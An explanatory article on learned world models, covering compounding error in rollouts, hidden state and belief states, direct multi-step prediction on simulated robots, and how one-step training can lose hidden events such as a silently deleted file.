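# Compounding error and lost hidden events in learned world models

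## World models, one-step prediction and hidden state

A world model is a learned model that predicts what an environment will do next, given past observations and actions. The environment can be a video game, a robot's workbench, a physical process or a text adventure. An *observation* is whatever the agent (the program or robot that chooses the actions) receives at one step, such as an image, a sensor reading or a text reply. In 1943 Kenneth Craik proposed that living things carry working models of the physical world in their minds and use them to try out actions before taking them. Around 1990 Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture turned the idea into a program that learns a model, plans with it and acts, all in one loop. The term has since spread, and the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory notes in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) that researchers have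 no consensus on what a world model fundamentally is. For an agent that has to choose between actions, the relevant kind of world model is one that predicts what each action will lead to.

Most learned world models are trained to predict one step and then run for many steps on their own predictions. Small errors can accumulate over those steps. An event may also leave no trace in the next observation, so the model never stores it, even though the event determines what happens much later. Both failures look like a wrong prediction far in the future, but they have different causes, and a fix for one may not help with the other.

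### What world models are for

Planning is the most direct use of a world model. The system in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) plans how to move a ball so that the scene matches a goal image. Before the real ball moves, a search procedure proposes sequences of actions, the model predicts where each one ends, and the planner prefers those whose predicted end is closest to the goal.

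An agent can also practise inside the model. Real practice is costly and slow, and in driving or robotics it can be dangerous. A model of how the environment behaves also carries over to new tasks, because a new task changes the goal but not the dynamics (Oh, 2026, *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*). Oh reserves "trajectory" for a sequence of real interactions and "rollout" for one that the model produces. In a *rollout*, the model predicts many steps by taking its own earlier predictions as input, and the *horizon* is the number of steps ahead.

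Some world models are built for simulation itself. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* generates worlds that a person can explore in real time, and the company also wants agents to learn skills in them. The model supports about a minute of continuous interaction. One limitation Google DeepMind lists is that visual details and object permanence (the persistence of things that have left the view) can drift, and the drift becomes more noticeable the longer a simulation runs.

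### One small model, taken apart

The usual design has three parts, and the model in *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models* (2026) is plain enough to describe almost completely. Its observation is a snapshot of a field, a list of 64 numbers. An *encoder*, a small neural network, turns those numbers into a *latent state*, which is the model's own internal summary of the situation (usually a vector, though in at least one system it is a text). A transition network takes the latent state at one moment and outputs the latent state one step later. A *decoder* turns a latent state back into an observation, here another 64 numbers. The example has no actions. Where an agent acts, the transition takes the action as a second input, so that one step of prediction looks like this:

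z₀ = E(x₀),  z₁ = f(z₀, a₀),  x̂₁ = D(z₁)

Here x₀ is the observation, a₀ is the action, E is the encoder, f is the transition function and D is the decoder. The hat on x̂₁ marks it as a prediction. A *one-step model* learns to predict only the next step.

To train it, take two consecutive snapshots from recorded data and encode both. Run the transition on the first latent state, and penalize the squared distance between the output and the latent state of the second snapshot. Then do the same with the next pair, starting again from the record. This is *teacher forcing*: every prediction in training starts from the true previous data, never from the model's own output. (There is a trap here. An encoder that turned every snapshot into the same vector would bring the penalty to zero while learning nothing, so the training procedure keeps the penalty from adjusting the target, and a slowly changing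 copy of the encoder supplies it.)

In use, the model has no recorded states to work from, so it starts each step from its own last prediction. Suppose a quantity starts at 100 and grows by 10 percent a step, but the model has learned 11 percent. Its first prediction is 111 instead of 110. Under teacher forcing, the tenth prediction starts from the true ninth value, 235.8, and comes out at 261.7 instead of 259.4, which is still less than 1 percent off. In a rollout, the tenth prediction builds on nine earlier errors and comes out at 283.9, more than 9 percent off. This is called *compounding error*. Prediction error grows along a rollout because each step after the first starts from an already wrong prediction. How fast it grows depends on how strongly the transition amplifies small differences between states, and in an environment that pulls nearby states together it may hardly grow at all.

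The training curve does not show this growth in rollout error. Wang, Cai and Hong (2026) prove in *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model* that for a process whose statistics do not change over time, the best one-step predictor has the same teacher-forced error at every horizon, regardless of its rollout error. They also show that some of the growth is unavoidable. In a noisy environment, even a perfect one-step model drifts away from what actually happens, because each random disturbance affects later steps.

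An obvious response is to train on several steps. A *latent rollout loss* starts from one encoded observation, repeatedly applies the transition to its own output, and penalizes the distance to the true latent state at each step. An *endpoint loss* penalizes only the final step of a multi-step prediction. The 64-number model trains with both teacher forcing and a latent rollout loss. *DREAMSTEER* (2026), a method for steering robot policies, alternates between the two, with four-step training rollouts, because the deployed model runs only on its own predictions.

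### Three ways to run a model forward

How much of this training helps depends on what passes from one step to the next, and there are three common arrangements.

A model can feed its predicted observations back in. It decodes x̂₁, encodes x̂₁ as if it were a real observation, and predicts x̂₂ from there. At each step, the model loses any fact that the predicted observation does not show, unless it also keeps a record of earlier steps.

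A rollout can also stay in latent space, where the transition runs on its own output, z₂ = f(z₁, a₁), then z₃ = f(z₂, a₂), with no observation in between. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) defines its rollout this way, as the one-step latent predictor composed with itself N times, and scores a plan on the final latent state alone. Decoding is then optional, and *deferred decoding* means advancing the latent state through several actions and decoding an observation only at the end. A fact that no image would show can survive this kind of rollout if the latent state holds it and the transition preserves it. Errors still carry over from each step to the next. The decoder can also become a weak point, because under the standard training terms of the 64-number model it is trained only on latent states at most one teacher-forced step from a real observation, and a long rollout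 ends far outside that range.

*Direct prediction* drops the feedback altogether. The model takes the starting state and the whole action sequence and outputs the state many steps ahead in one pass:

z₃ = g(z₀, a₀, a₁, a₂)

The model g never takes an intermediate prediction as input, so errors in intermediate predictions can't affect its output, but it is harder to learn. Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the version with a separate function for each horizon, which will likely have more parameters to train. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning*, add that supervising only the endpoint gives weak information about which part of a long sequence went wrong. g also has to account for every interaction among the actions at once, whereas f handles them one at a time.

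### What the observation leaves out

The examples so far have assumed that an observation contains everything relevant, but usually it does not. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) starts with a robot in an office building that sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner and sometimes overshoots when it turns. Such a robot needs some memory of where it has been as well as a map.

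The standard formalism is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. It consists of a set of true states S, a set of actions A and a set of possible observations Ω, together with three functions. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a taken in state s leads to state s′. O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observation o once the agent has taken action a and landed in s′. R(s, a) is the expected reward. The agent never receives s. What it has is the *history*: all its observations and actions up to now. The part of the environment's true condition that the current observation does not show is the *hidden state*. (Engineers also use that phrase for the internal activations of a neural network, which is a different thing entirely.)

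Hidden state is easy to confuse with randomness, but memory helps predict only hidden state. Moerland and colleagues give the example of an agent with a first-person view, which cannot see what is behind it but can remember what it saw there a few steps earlier. No amount of memory would help predict a fair coin toss.

Given the history, the best available description of the situation is the *belief state*, the probability distribution over true states given everything the agent has observed and done. Kaelbling and colleagues work through a corridor of four cells in a row. Cell 3 is the goal and looks different, while cells 1, 2 and 4 look exactly the same. The agent starts in one of those three, each with probability one third. It moves east. A move works nine times in ten and otherwise goes the wrong way, and an agent that runs into a wall stays put. Before the agent looks, the probability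 that it has reached the goal is one third, most of it coming from cell 2. Then it sees a blank cell. That rules out the goal, and the remaining two thirds of the probability have to be scaled up to one, which gives 0.1 for cell 1 and 0.45 each for cells 2 and 4. After another move east and another blank cell the numbers are 0.1, 0.164 and 0.736. The general rule does the same thing in one line:

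b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

Both observations were blank, but over two steps the belief went from an even split to nearly three to one in favor of cell 4. A model that kept only the latest observation would not capture either change.

The belief state is a *sufficient statistic* of the history, which means that once the agent has it, knowing more about the past adds no information about the current state or the future. Computing it requires a list of the true states and the correct T and O, and a learned model usually has none of these.

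### State as a set of predictions

Littman, Sutton and Singh (2001), in *Predictive Representations of State*, define state through predictions about *tests*, without naming any true states. A test is a sequence of actions paired with observations, and its prediction is the probability of getting those observations if the agent takes those actions. Singh, James and Rudary (2004), in *Predictive State Representations*, arrange these predictions in an infinite table with a row for every possible history and a column for every possible test. Two histories with identical rows are interchangeable because no future test can distinguish them.

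A *predictive state*, then, is a summary of the history that gives the same predictions as the full history for every future action sequence. Wang, Gao and colleagues write the condition for a learned state Z and a horizon K as

p(next K outcomes | history, next K actions) = p(next K outcomes | Z, next K actions)

The K in this equation matters a great deal, and a toy system of Littman and colleagues shows why. It has five states in a line, with the reset state on the far right. The action *float* moves the system one state left or right at random, except that at either end it may stay where it is. The action *reset* jumps to the reset state from anywhere. The observation is always 0, except that a reset gives 1 when the system is already in the reset state. A float therefore always gives 0, but the probability that a reset gives 1 depends on the number of floats since the last reset. It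 is 1 after no floats, 0.5 after one or two, 0.375 after three or four, and falls toward 0.2.

After a history of either one float or two, another float gives 0 and a reset gives 1 with probability 0.5. A latent state that only had to satisfy the condition for K = 1 could therefore merge the two histories. But after one more float, a reset gives 1 with probability 0.5 in the first case and 0.375 in the second, so the merged state has lost information needed to predict the observation two steps ahead.

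One-step prediction can be enough in principle. By the chain rule of probability, a long prediction is a product of one-step predictions, each conditional on a history one step longer, so a model that is right for one step after *every* full history is right about all futures. The problem arises when a limited summary replaces the history and one-step accuracy alone decides what goes into the summary. A common remedy is to use a window of the last few observations and actions, but this does not always work. Littman and colleagues note that no window of fixed length can model float/reset exactly, whereas a belief over the five states can. They note that two predictions, updated at each step, are also enough: the probability of a 1 after an immediate reset, and the probability of a 0 and then a 1 after a float and a reset.

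Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, stresses that an agent's state can be good enough to predict observations and still blur differences in reward that should change the agent's choice. An exact belief state keeps the information needed for both prediction and choice, given correct transition, observation and reward models.

### Two questions for every case

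Each float away from the reset state is a small example of a *hidden event*, a change in hidden state that does not affect the next observation but does affect a later one. When any world model fails at a long horizon, we can ask whether its error grows along the rollout and whether its latent state ever contained the information it needed.

A float/reset model whose latent state holds only the last observation correctly predicts 0 at every step of a twenty-float rollout. When a reset follows, though, it makes the same prediction however many floats came before it. If that prediction is 0.2, it is almost exactly right after twenty floats but off by 0.3 after one, so the error is largest at the short horizon, the reverse of compounding. Giving the model the true observation at every step, the surest cure for compounding error, would not help, because the true observation after a float is 0,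 which the model had already predicted.

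## Simulated robots: predicting the endpoint instead of each step

The float/reset model goes wrong without any compounding error. Simulated robots are the opposite case if each observation lists the position and velocity of every joint. Those numbers and the next action determine the next state, so remembering earlier steps would add nothing. In *Beyond Myopic World Models*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested direct prediction on four such robots with their Direct Prediction World Model (DPWM). At 100 steps, it was usually far more accurate than two models that predict the intermediate states first. Some short algebra shows why a rollout might do badly here and when it might not.

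### How far a rollout can drift

Let f be the true transition function and f̂ the learned one. The derivation assumes that the learned model's error in a single step is at most e from any state. It also assumes that two states a distance d apart are at most L·d apart after the same action in the true environment. L is called the *Lipschitz constant*. Small differences between states can grow if L is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1.

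Write E_k for the error after k steps of a rollout. At the next step the model starts from a state that is already off by E_k. Even a perfect model could now end up L·E_k from the truth, simply because it started in the wrong place. The learned model adds up to e of its own:

E_{k+1} ≤ L·E_k + e

The rollout begins at a true state, so E₀ = 0. Then E₁ is at most e, E₂ is at most e + Le, E₃ is at most e + Le + L²e, and in general

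E_K ≤ e(1 + L + L² + … + L^(K−1))

Take a rollout of 50 steps. With L = 0.9 the sum in brackets is 9.95, so the error can't exceed about ten one-step errors, and a longer rollout hardly changes that because the sum never passes 10. With L = 1 the sum is 50. With L = 1.1 it is 1,164, and doubling the horizon to 100 steps raises it to about 138,000. A model that misplaces a joint by a tenth of a millimetre per step could therefore be off by one millimetre after 50 steps in the first system and by nearly twelve centimetres in the last. (The quantity that grew by 10 percent a step in the earlier example had an L of 1.1.)

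An error in the starting state adds a separate term, which *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) gives as L^K times that error, where K is the number of steps. Over 50 steps, the starting error grows by a factor of about 117 if L = 1.1 and shrinks to about 0.5% of its original size if L = 0.9.

These are upper bounds on the error, and they are sometimes far too high, so a large L is a reason to be careful but a poor predictor of which model will fail. Song and Cai modelled environments made of linked nodes and estimated an amplification factor per step, equivalent to L, for each kind of network. Where every node was linked to every other, the factor was about 225. Over 32 steps that would let an error grow by a factor with more than seventy digits, yet the median error they measured at step 32 was 0.00017. Networks with a few heavily connected hubs had a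 factor of only 24, but their rollouts diverged in all three runs.

The formula also holds when L is the sensitivity of the learned model instead of the environment, as in *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026). In that version, e only has to cover the model's errors at true states, which teacher forcing measures. But a one-step loss does not directly limit this L, so a model with a low training loss may still amplify its mistakes.

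### What a one-step loss leaves out

Li and colleagues describe two mismatches between one-step training and a long rollout. One is that the model trains on recorded inputs but receives its own outputs during the rollout, and these may include states that no robot has ever been in, such as a pose with one foot slightly inside the floor. The model wasn't trained on such inputs, so its error on them may be well above its training loss. Direct prediction avoids this mismatch because its inputs are a true state and a list of actions in both training and use.

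The other mismatch concerns how much each transition counts. Suppose that the model's weights θ change a little. The change in the rollout's endpoint is a sum over all the steps:

∂ŝ_K/∂θ = Σ_k J_{k→K} · ∂f̂(ŝ_k, a_k)/∂θ

The last factor is the effect of the weights on step k alone. J_{k→K} is the product of the derivatives of all later steps, and it gives how a small change in the state just after step k affects the endpoint. In a one-number system with a constant sensitivity of 1.1, a mistake in the first of 50 steps is 107 times larger by the end, while a mistake in the last step is not amplified. With a sensitivity of 0.9, a mistake in the last step matters about 175 times as much as one in the first. A one-step loss gives all transitions equal weight in both cases.

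This argument assumes that f̂ can't match every transition exactly. If it could, the weighting wouldn't matter, because zero error at each step gives zero error at the end. *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (Somalwar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger result for stable linear systems whose state is fully visible. Given plenty of data, the one-step model has the lowest error at long horizons too, followed by a one-step model trained on a multi-step loss. A direct predictor comes last because it has to learn separate parameters for each horizon. A neural network that models a humanoid's footfalls is well outside those assumptions, but the result shows that full visibility alone doesn't favour direct prediction.

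A step-by-step model could also get the right weighting from the chain rule if it were unrolled for all K steps and trained with the loss on the endpoint. This is hard in practice because training has to pass gradients back through K copies of the model, so memory use grows with K and the gradients tend to vanish or explode.

### One pass from start to finish

Direct prediction is an older idea. In *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019) trained a separate function for each number of steps, each starting from the true first state. On three small control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, their agents matched or outperformed agents with a one-step model at horizons of up to eight steps. But training H functions takes H times as much computation as training one, which makes the method unattractive at a hundred steps.

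DPWM uses a single set of weights for every horizon. In the notation of the previous section, it computes

x̂_K = D(g(E(x₀), φ(a₀, a₁, …, a_{K−1})))

The encoder E turns the starting observation into 256 numbers. The new part is the action-sequence encoder φ, a Transformer. In this type of network, each element of a sequence can draw on the others, here within a window of 20 actions that extends both backwards and forwards in time. φ averages its outputs over the whole sequence to produce one vector of 256 numbers, whether there were five actions or a hundred. The dynamics network g combines this vector with the encoded starting state. Each of its ten blocks receives both vectors as input. For the robots, the last layer of g outputs the final positions and velocities directly, so there is no separate decoder.

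The loss is the squared distance between the predicted and the true final observation. Training draws a horizon for each example, between 1 and a maximum that is normally 100. The computation includes no intermediate states, and the gradient path is equally deep for every horizon.

### Four robots, two kinds of data

The robots come from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated tasks. They are a running cheetah (18 numbers for positions and velocities), a humanoid (55), a one-legged hopper (14) and a two-legged walker (18). Li and colleagues collected one dataset per robot with random actions. They collected another with a skilled controller, mixing in short bursts of random actions because the controller alone keeps repeating much the same movement.

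They compared DPWM with MoSim and the Any-step Dynamics Model (ADM). MoSim has rigid-body physics built in and predicts one step at a time. ADM, which Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Any-step Dynamics Model Improves Future Predictions for Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning*, is a recurrent network that updates a latent state as it processes each action in turn. It can jump several steps at once, but its published settings train it on jumps of only two or three steps. The limit in this comparison was three, so ADM had to chain jumps together to predict further ahead.

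Each cell below gives the mean squared error of the final state for DPWM / ADM / MoSim. The errors combine position and velocity, so they are comparable within a row but not between robots.

| Robot and data | 1 step | 16 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, random | 0.028 / 0.035 / 0.052 | 0.092 / 1.86 / 0.233 | 0.185 / 1.72 / 0.322 | 0.511 / 1.79 / 0.319 |
| Cheetah, skilled | 0.189 / 0.262 / 0.280 | 0.292 / 17.4 / 1.82 | 0.445 / 25.6 / 11.0 | 1.38 / 34.1 / failed |
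| Humanoid, random | 0.245 / 0.272 / 0.338 | 0.917 / 10.8 / 3.06 | 2.67 / 17.9 / 4.52 | 3.28 / 18.3 / 5.25 |
| Humanoid, skilled | 0.281 / 0.391 / 0.689 | 1.90 / 28.5 / 9.25 | 5.78 / 49.5 / 17.5 | 7.78 / 51.0 / 20.4 |
| Hopper, random | 0.373 / 0.496 / 0.011 | 0.405 / 0.673 / 0.189 | 0.408 / 1.09 / 0.416 | 0.598 / 1.10 / 0.598 |
| Hopper, skilled | 0.082 / 0.025 / 0.045 | 0.125 / 5.42 / 0.563 | 0.273 / 14.9 / 30.3 | 2.72 / 15.4 / failed |
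| Walker, random | 0.062 / 0.078 / 0.069 | 1.75 / 2.43 / 1.77 | 1.16 / 3.88 / 15.4 | 1.68 / 3.86 / failed |
| Walker, skilled | 0.191 / 0.118 / 0.348 | 2.04 / 15.0 / 11.9 | 3.71 / 55.8 / 33.8 | 18.9 / 44.1 / failed |

DPWM has the lowest error in 27 of the 32 comparisons. On the cheetah with random actions, its error at 100 steps is 0.185, compared with 1.72 for ADM and 0.322 for MoSim. "Failed" means MoSim's rollout became numerically unstable and produced no finite result. This happened in half of the 200-step tests.

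DPWM does not always win. On the hopper with random actions, MoSim's one-step error is about 35 times lower than DPWM's, and MoSim still leads at 16 steps. ADM wins at one step on the hopper and the walker with skilled data. A model built for short steps can be much better at them, but that doesn't explain why MoSim also wins on the cheetah with random actions at 200 steps, with an error of 0.319 against 0.511. MoSim's error there hardly changes between 100 and 200 steps, while DPWM's nearly triples, and 200 steps is twice the longest horizon in DPWM's training. On the hopper with skilled data, DPWM's error grows tenfold over the same range.

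On the cheetah with random actions, ADM's error is 1.86 at step 16, 1.72 at step 100 and 1.79 at step 200, so it has roughly levelled off by step 16.

### The loss or the architecture?

DPWM differs from ADM in both its network and its training horizon, so the table alone doesn't show which difference matters. To separate the two, Li and colleagues retrained ADM with the endpoint loss at horizons of up to 100 steps, without changing its architecture. They did this only for the humanoid, with skilled data, and measured error on normalized states, which puts all variables on a common scale.

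At 100 steps, the original ADM had an error of 0.776, the ADM retrained with a longer horizon 0.300, and DPWM 0.266. Retraining closed more than nine tenths of the gap between the original ADM and DPWM, and did the same at 16 and 200 steps. However, it raised ADM's error at one step from 0.139 to 0.345.

The retrained ADM still updates its latent state one action at a time, for up to a hundred actions, so it is an example of deferred decoding with an endpoint loss. It nearly matched DPWM, which suggests that recurrence itself does little harm, at least on this one robot. Accuracy depends far more on whether training ever penalized errors in predicting distant outcomes.

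Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, found a similar trade-off in ten 20-second recordings of a four-legged robot, using a model that does feed its own predictions back in. Singh rebuilt a published recurrent model and trained one version with teacher forcing and another on its own eight-step rollouts, holding out each recording once. At 368 steps, a little over seven seconds, the teacher-forced version had 5.9 times the error of the rollout-trained version, and its error was higher on all ten recordings. It also did worse than a constant guess of the average state on the two recordings where Singh compared them. At a single step, the teacher-forced version was slightly better, though on only six of the ten recordings.

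Training over eight steps thus helped at 368 steps. DPWM, by contrast, was trained on horizons of up to 50 steps, and its error rose sharply as soon as the test went past that. A step-by-step model can always apply the same function once more, but DPWM predicts the endpoint directly, so it must generalize to action sequences longer than any in its training.

### A harder function to learn

Li and colleagues are frank that direct prediction moves the difficulty instead of removing it. If δ_K is the largest error of the direct model at horizon K, then its guarantee beats the rollout's only when

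δ_K < e(1 + L + L² + … + L^(K−1))

At 50 steps and L = 1.1, the direct model's error has to stay under 1,164 times the one-step error. At L = 0.9, it has to stay under ten times. The mathematics doesn't keep δ_K small, so its growth has to be measured, and on these robots it mostly grew slowly up to the training horizon. Raising the maximum training horizon to 400 steps made the model worse at very short horizons and left it about the same at most others, but after training on skilled actions it predicted the results of random actions better.

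A direct model needs the whole list of actions in advance. A planner that compares fixed lists can supply one, but an agent that reacts to each new state cannot, because it has to know its current state before it can choose an action. Asadi and colleagues handled this by predicting each intermediate state directly from the starting state and using it only to pick the next action. The model never receives its own output as a starting state, but a wrong intermediate prediction can still lead to a wrong action, which introduces error into later predictions.

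Independent predictions may also be inconsistent with each other. DPWM can produce a whole trajectory by predicting step 1, step 2 and so on, each from the same starting state, but its training does not require the state predicted for step 41 to be reachable from the state predicted for step 40.

### Keeping rollouts short

For years, the usual way to limit compounding error was to keep rollouts short. In *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), Janner, Fu and colleagues started each rollout from a real recorded state, ran the model for a few steps and added the results to the agent's training data. On a simulated four-legged robot, their agent needed 300,000 real steps to match the performance that a strong *model-free* method (one that learns from experience without predicting the environment) reached with three million. On a simulated hopping robot, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts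 from 1 step to 15 during training, though single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. The model was still accurate enough for rollouts of 200 steps, but the agent learned less from them than from shorter ones. At 500 steps, the model was too inaccurate to be useful.

A fifteen-step rollout never gets far from recorded states, and it can't show a consequence that arrives at step 300. *ADM-v2* (Lin, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that cutting rollouts short keeps an agent from ever visiting some states at the edge of its data and so distorts its estimates of how good those states are. The paper's model simulates complete episodes. It divides an episode into windows, advances a latent state through each window from the actions alone, and feeds a predicted state back in only at the boundary between windows. Agents trained on these full-length rollouts reached state-of-the-art results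 on D4RL and NeoRL, two standard collections of tasks for learning from fixed data.

Another approach is to keep the long rollouts and try to estimate their error. A common method is to train several predictors and penalize plans that rely on predictions where they disagree. Singh tested a published version on the four-legged robot. The disagreement ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 at 100 steps, but badly understated their size. The true value fell within one standard deviation of the prediction 4.6 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for a well-calibrated model. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* lists uncertainty estimates among the remedies that help, but says no remedy so far eliminates the problem.

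### How much to blame on compounding

*A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) argues that theory doesn't support the view that compounding error makes learned models worse than model-free methods. The standard bound on the error in an agent's predicted total reward grows in proportion to the horizon for a learned model, but often with the square of the horizon for popular model-free planning methods. At an effective horizon of 100 steps, these factors are 100 and 10,000.

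Jiang tentatively suggests that learned models so often do worse in practice because practitioners minimize the wrong one-step error. The theorem measures how much probability the model assigns to the wrong next states. Most deep-learning models output a single next state, and training minimizes its squared distance from the true one. If such a model puts a joint even slightly off its true position, it has assigned all its probability to a state that doesn't occur. By the theorem's measure the model is completely wrong, so the theorem guarantees nothing useful about it. A small squared distance is good enough if the expected future reward changes smoothly with the state. That assumption seems reasonable for joint angles in mid-air, but less so at the instant when a foot may or may not touch the ground.

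This doesn't contradict the Lipschitz bound, which is about distance between states, not reward. But it limits what the robot results can establish, because Li and colleagues measured the error of predicted states and did not test whether an agent that plans with DPWM performs better.

Compounding error also depends heavily on the environment. Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, trained one-step networks on a three-variable linear system in which they could set the *eigenvalues*, the factors by which disturbances shrink or grow at each step. When the eigenvalues were well below 1, the rollout error soon levelled off. Near 1 it grew quickly, and above 1 it diverged too fast to plot. More noise raised the error but didn't make it diverge faster. Network depth, the amount of training data, and an increase from 3 variables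 to 81 with comparable dynamics all made little difference. They caution that in most cases the predictions are already useless for control by the time the error levels off. ADM's flat line on the cheetah looks like an example of this.

Lambert and colleagues compared only models trained on one-step prediction. The humanoid experiment keeps the same robot but changes the training horizon, and the error at 100 steps falls by more than half. So the environment may largely determine the error curve of a one-step model, but a different loss can change that curve substantially.

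### What one observation can't supply

All of these robot results depend on a complete starting state, because DPWM's only inputs are one observation and the actions. If the cheetah's observation listed positions but no velocities, two cheetahs in the same pose, one running forwards and one sliding backwards, would have identical observations. Training with squared error would push the model towards the average of their two endpoints, which may be a state that neither reaches. A longer training horizon wouldn't help, because the input would still lack the velocities.

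Li and colleagues ran one experiment of this kind on the video game Pong, where DPWM had to predict later frames from a single image and the list of actions. A still image does not show which way the ball is moving, yet the predicted frames stayed close to the real ones for about 70 steps. A likely reason is that the player in the recordings followed a fixed rule that moves the paddle to follow the ball, so the list of actions reveals much of the ball's path. A misplaced ball would also barely affect the test result, because it covers only a few of the image's 25,600 pixels. An agent that plans its own moves could not infer the ball's path from the actions, because it has to choose them before the ball has moved.

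## A deleted file and a taxi route: how hidden events are lost

Two consecutive frames of Pong would have shown which way the ball was moving, but DPWM received only one. A model can also receive a fact and lose it before it is needed. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a computer terminal. Deleting report.txt may print nothing, but a later command to display the file should return an error.

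In a variant of this example constructed to give exact numbers, a terminal session opens with a line that shows whether a certain setting is on, and no later command shows the setting again. The setting is on in 10 percent of sessions. The agent then runs a script that deletes a file if the setting is on and prints nothing either way. One of the next 200 steps reads the file and returns its contents, or an error message if the file was deleted.

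### What makes an event hidden

Let h and h′ be two histories, and let o₁, o₂, … be the observations that follow the actions a₁, a₂, … The difference between the histories is hidden if the next observation has the same distribution after both, whatever the agent does:

p(o₁ | h, a₁) = p(o₁ | h′, a₁) for every action a₁

but some longer sequence of K actions would bring the difference out:

p(o₁, …, o_K | h, a₁, …, a_K) ≠ p(o₁, …, o_K | h′, a₁, …, a_K)

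A hidden event is a step at which the true states in the two cases become different while the observation stays the same. In the terminal session, h contains the line "setting on" and h′ the line "setting off". Before the script runs, every possible next action gets the same reply in both cases. Reading the file returns its contents, and running the script returns nothing. But the script deletes the file only after h, and this deletion is the hidden event. Reading the file next gives an error after h and the contents after h′, so the second condition holds with K = 2.

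K = 2 is the earliest point at which the difference can show. If the agent doesn't touch the file for another 150 steps, the record won't show the difference until then. In other environments, the difference can't show early whatever the agent does. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a simplified Connect-4 in which players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. Any two boards with no full column therefore allow the same next moves. For one pair of boards, the shortest sequence that is legal on one and illegal on the other has four moves, while about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves are legal on both. If the columns are 1,000 disks high, a model that ignores the board and picks a column at random still proposes a legal move in more than 99 percent of states.

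### Why one-step training is right in principle

None of this makes one-step training wrong in principle, because the chain rule turns a long prediction into a product of one-step predictions. For two steps:

p(o₁, o₂ | h, a₁, a₂) = p(o₁ | h, a₁) · p(o₂ | h, a₁, o₁, a₂)

In the terminal session, the first factor is the same with the setting on or off, because the script prints nothing either way. The second factor differs, because h still contains the opening line. An exact one-step model that reads the whole history needs no separate memory of the deletion. When the agent asks for the file, the model can work out from the history that it is gone.

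Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, state the general version for language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For any distribution over sequences, some next-token predictor reproduces it exactly. Vafa and colleagues prove a related result for worlds with finitely many states and fixed rules. If a model allows exactly the legal next tokens after every legal sequence, it also allows exactly the legal sequences of any length. Both results require exact prediction. The random Connect-4 player chooses a legal move 99 percent of the time while ignoring the board.

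One-step training can also work in practice. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a transformer on a process that emits two random bits and then a third bit, which is 1 if the first two differ. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but it is needed to predict the third. The process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-bit prediction. The researchers used linear regression to estimate the belief state from the network's activations. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95) but poorly matched distances between next-bit predictions (R² = 0.31).

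So the network kept distinctions that its next output did not need, but the researchers could recover them only by combining the activations of all layers. The final layer, which only has to produce the next prediction, did not contain them. A world model that used this layer as its latent state would lack the first bit.

### How the fact gets lost anyway

The simplest case is a model that receives only the latest observation. By the time the agent reads the file, that observation is the reply to some unrelated command, and it is the same whether or not the file exists. More data or a different loss won't help, but a longer input can. On a small rotating system that Wang and colleagues built, a network that read eight observations did far better than one that read only the latest, though both were trained with the same one-step loss.

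Many latent world models compress the history into a fixed-size vector and update it at every step. Between the script and the read, the setting may have to stay in that vector through more than a hundred updates without affecting the next observation. It takes up room throughout, but keeping it lowers the one-step loss only at the read.

If the predictor can read the history as well as the latent state, the latent state need not contain the fact. *Textual Belief States for World Models* (2026) calls such a design leaky, because accurate predictions then don't show that the latent state is informative. Ordinary language models may work in a similar way. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) examined how they handle texts that describe the contents of several boxes, list a series of changes, and then ask about one box. Probes of CodeLlama-13B, a language model for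 code, found no sign that it updates the box's contents one change at a time. Instead, it seemed to combine all the changes at the last token, once the question is known. That may be enough to answer the question, but a latent rollout that began in the middle of the text might start without the boxes' current contents.

Recurrent models also have trouble learning over long distances. To learn that the setting matters, training has to send an error signal from the read back to the opening line through every update in between. If each update shrinks the signal by 5 percent, about one part in 2,200 is left after 150 updates. Training procedures often cut the signal off after a fixed number of steps, so earlier lines receive none. A transformer avoids this problem as long as both lines fit in its input, because attention links any two positions there directly.

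Teacher forcing can also deprive the model of practice at remembering a deletion over many steps. Suppose the agent lists the directory at step 50 and reads the file at step 120. During training, the history at step 120 includes the true listing, which shows that the file is missing. The model can predict the result of the read from that listing without remembering the deletion itself.

Bachmann and Nagarajan studied the same effect in a planning puzzle. A graph has a central node with several separate arms. The input lists the connections in scrambled order and names the centre and the far end of one arm, and the model has to output the path between them. Only the first step is hard, because the model has to trace the right arm back from its end. At every later step, the model can look up the next node, since teacher forcing always supplies the correct previous node and only one connection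 leads onward from it. The network learns this lookup, which fits nearly all of the training data, and only one token per example is left to teach it to plan ahead. A transformer and Mamba, a more recurrent network, both failed completely on new graphs of the kind they had trained on.

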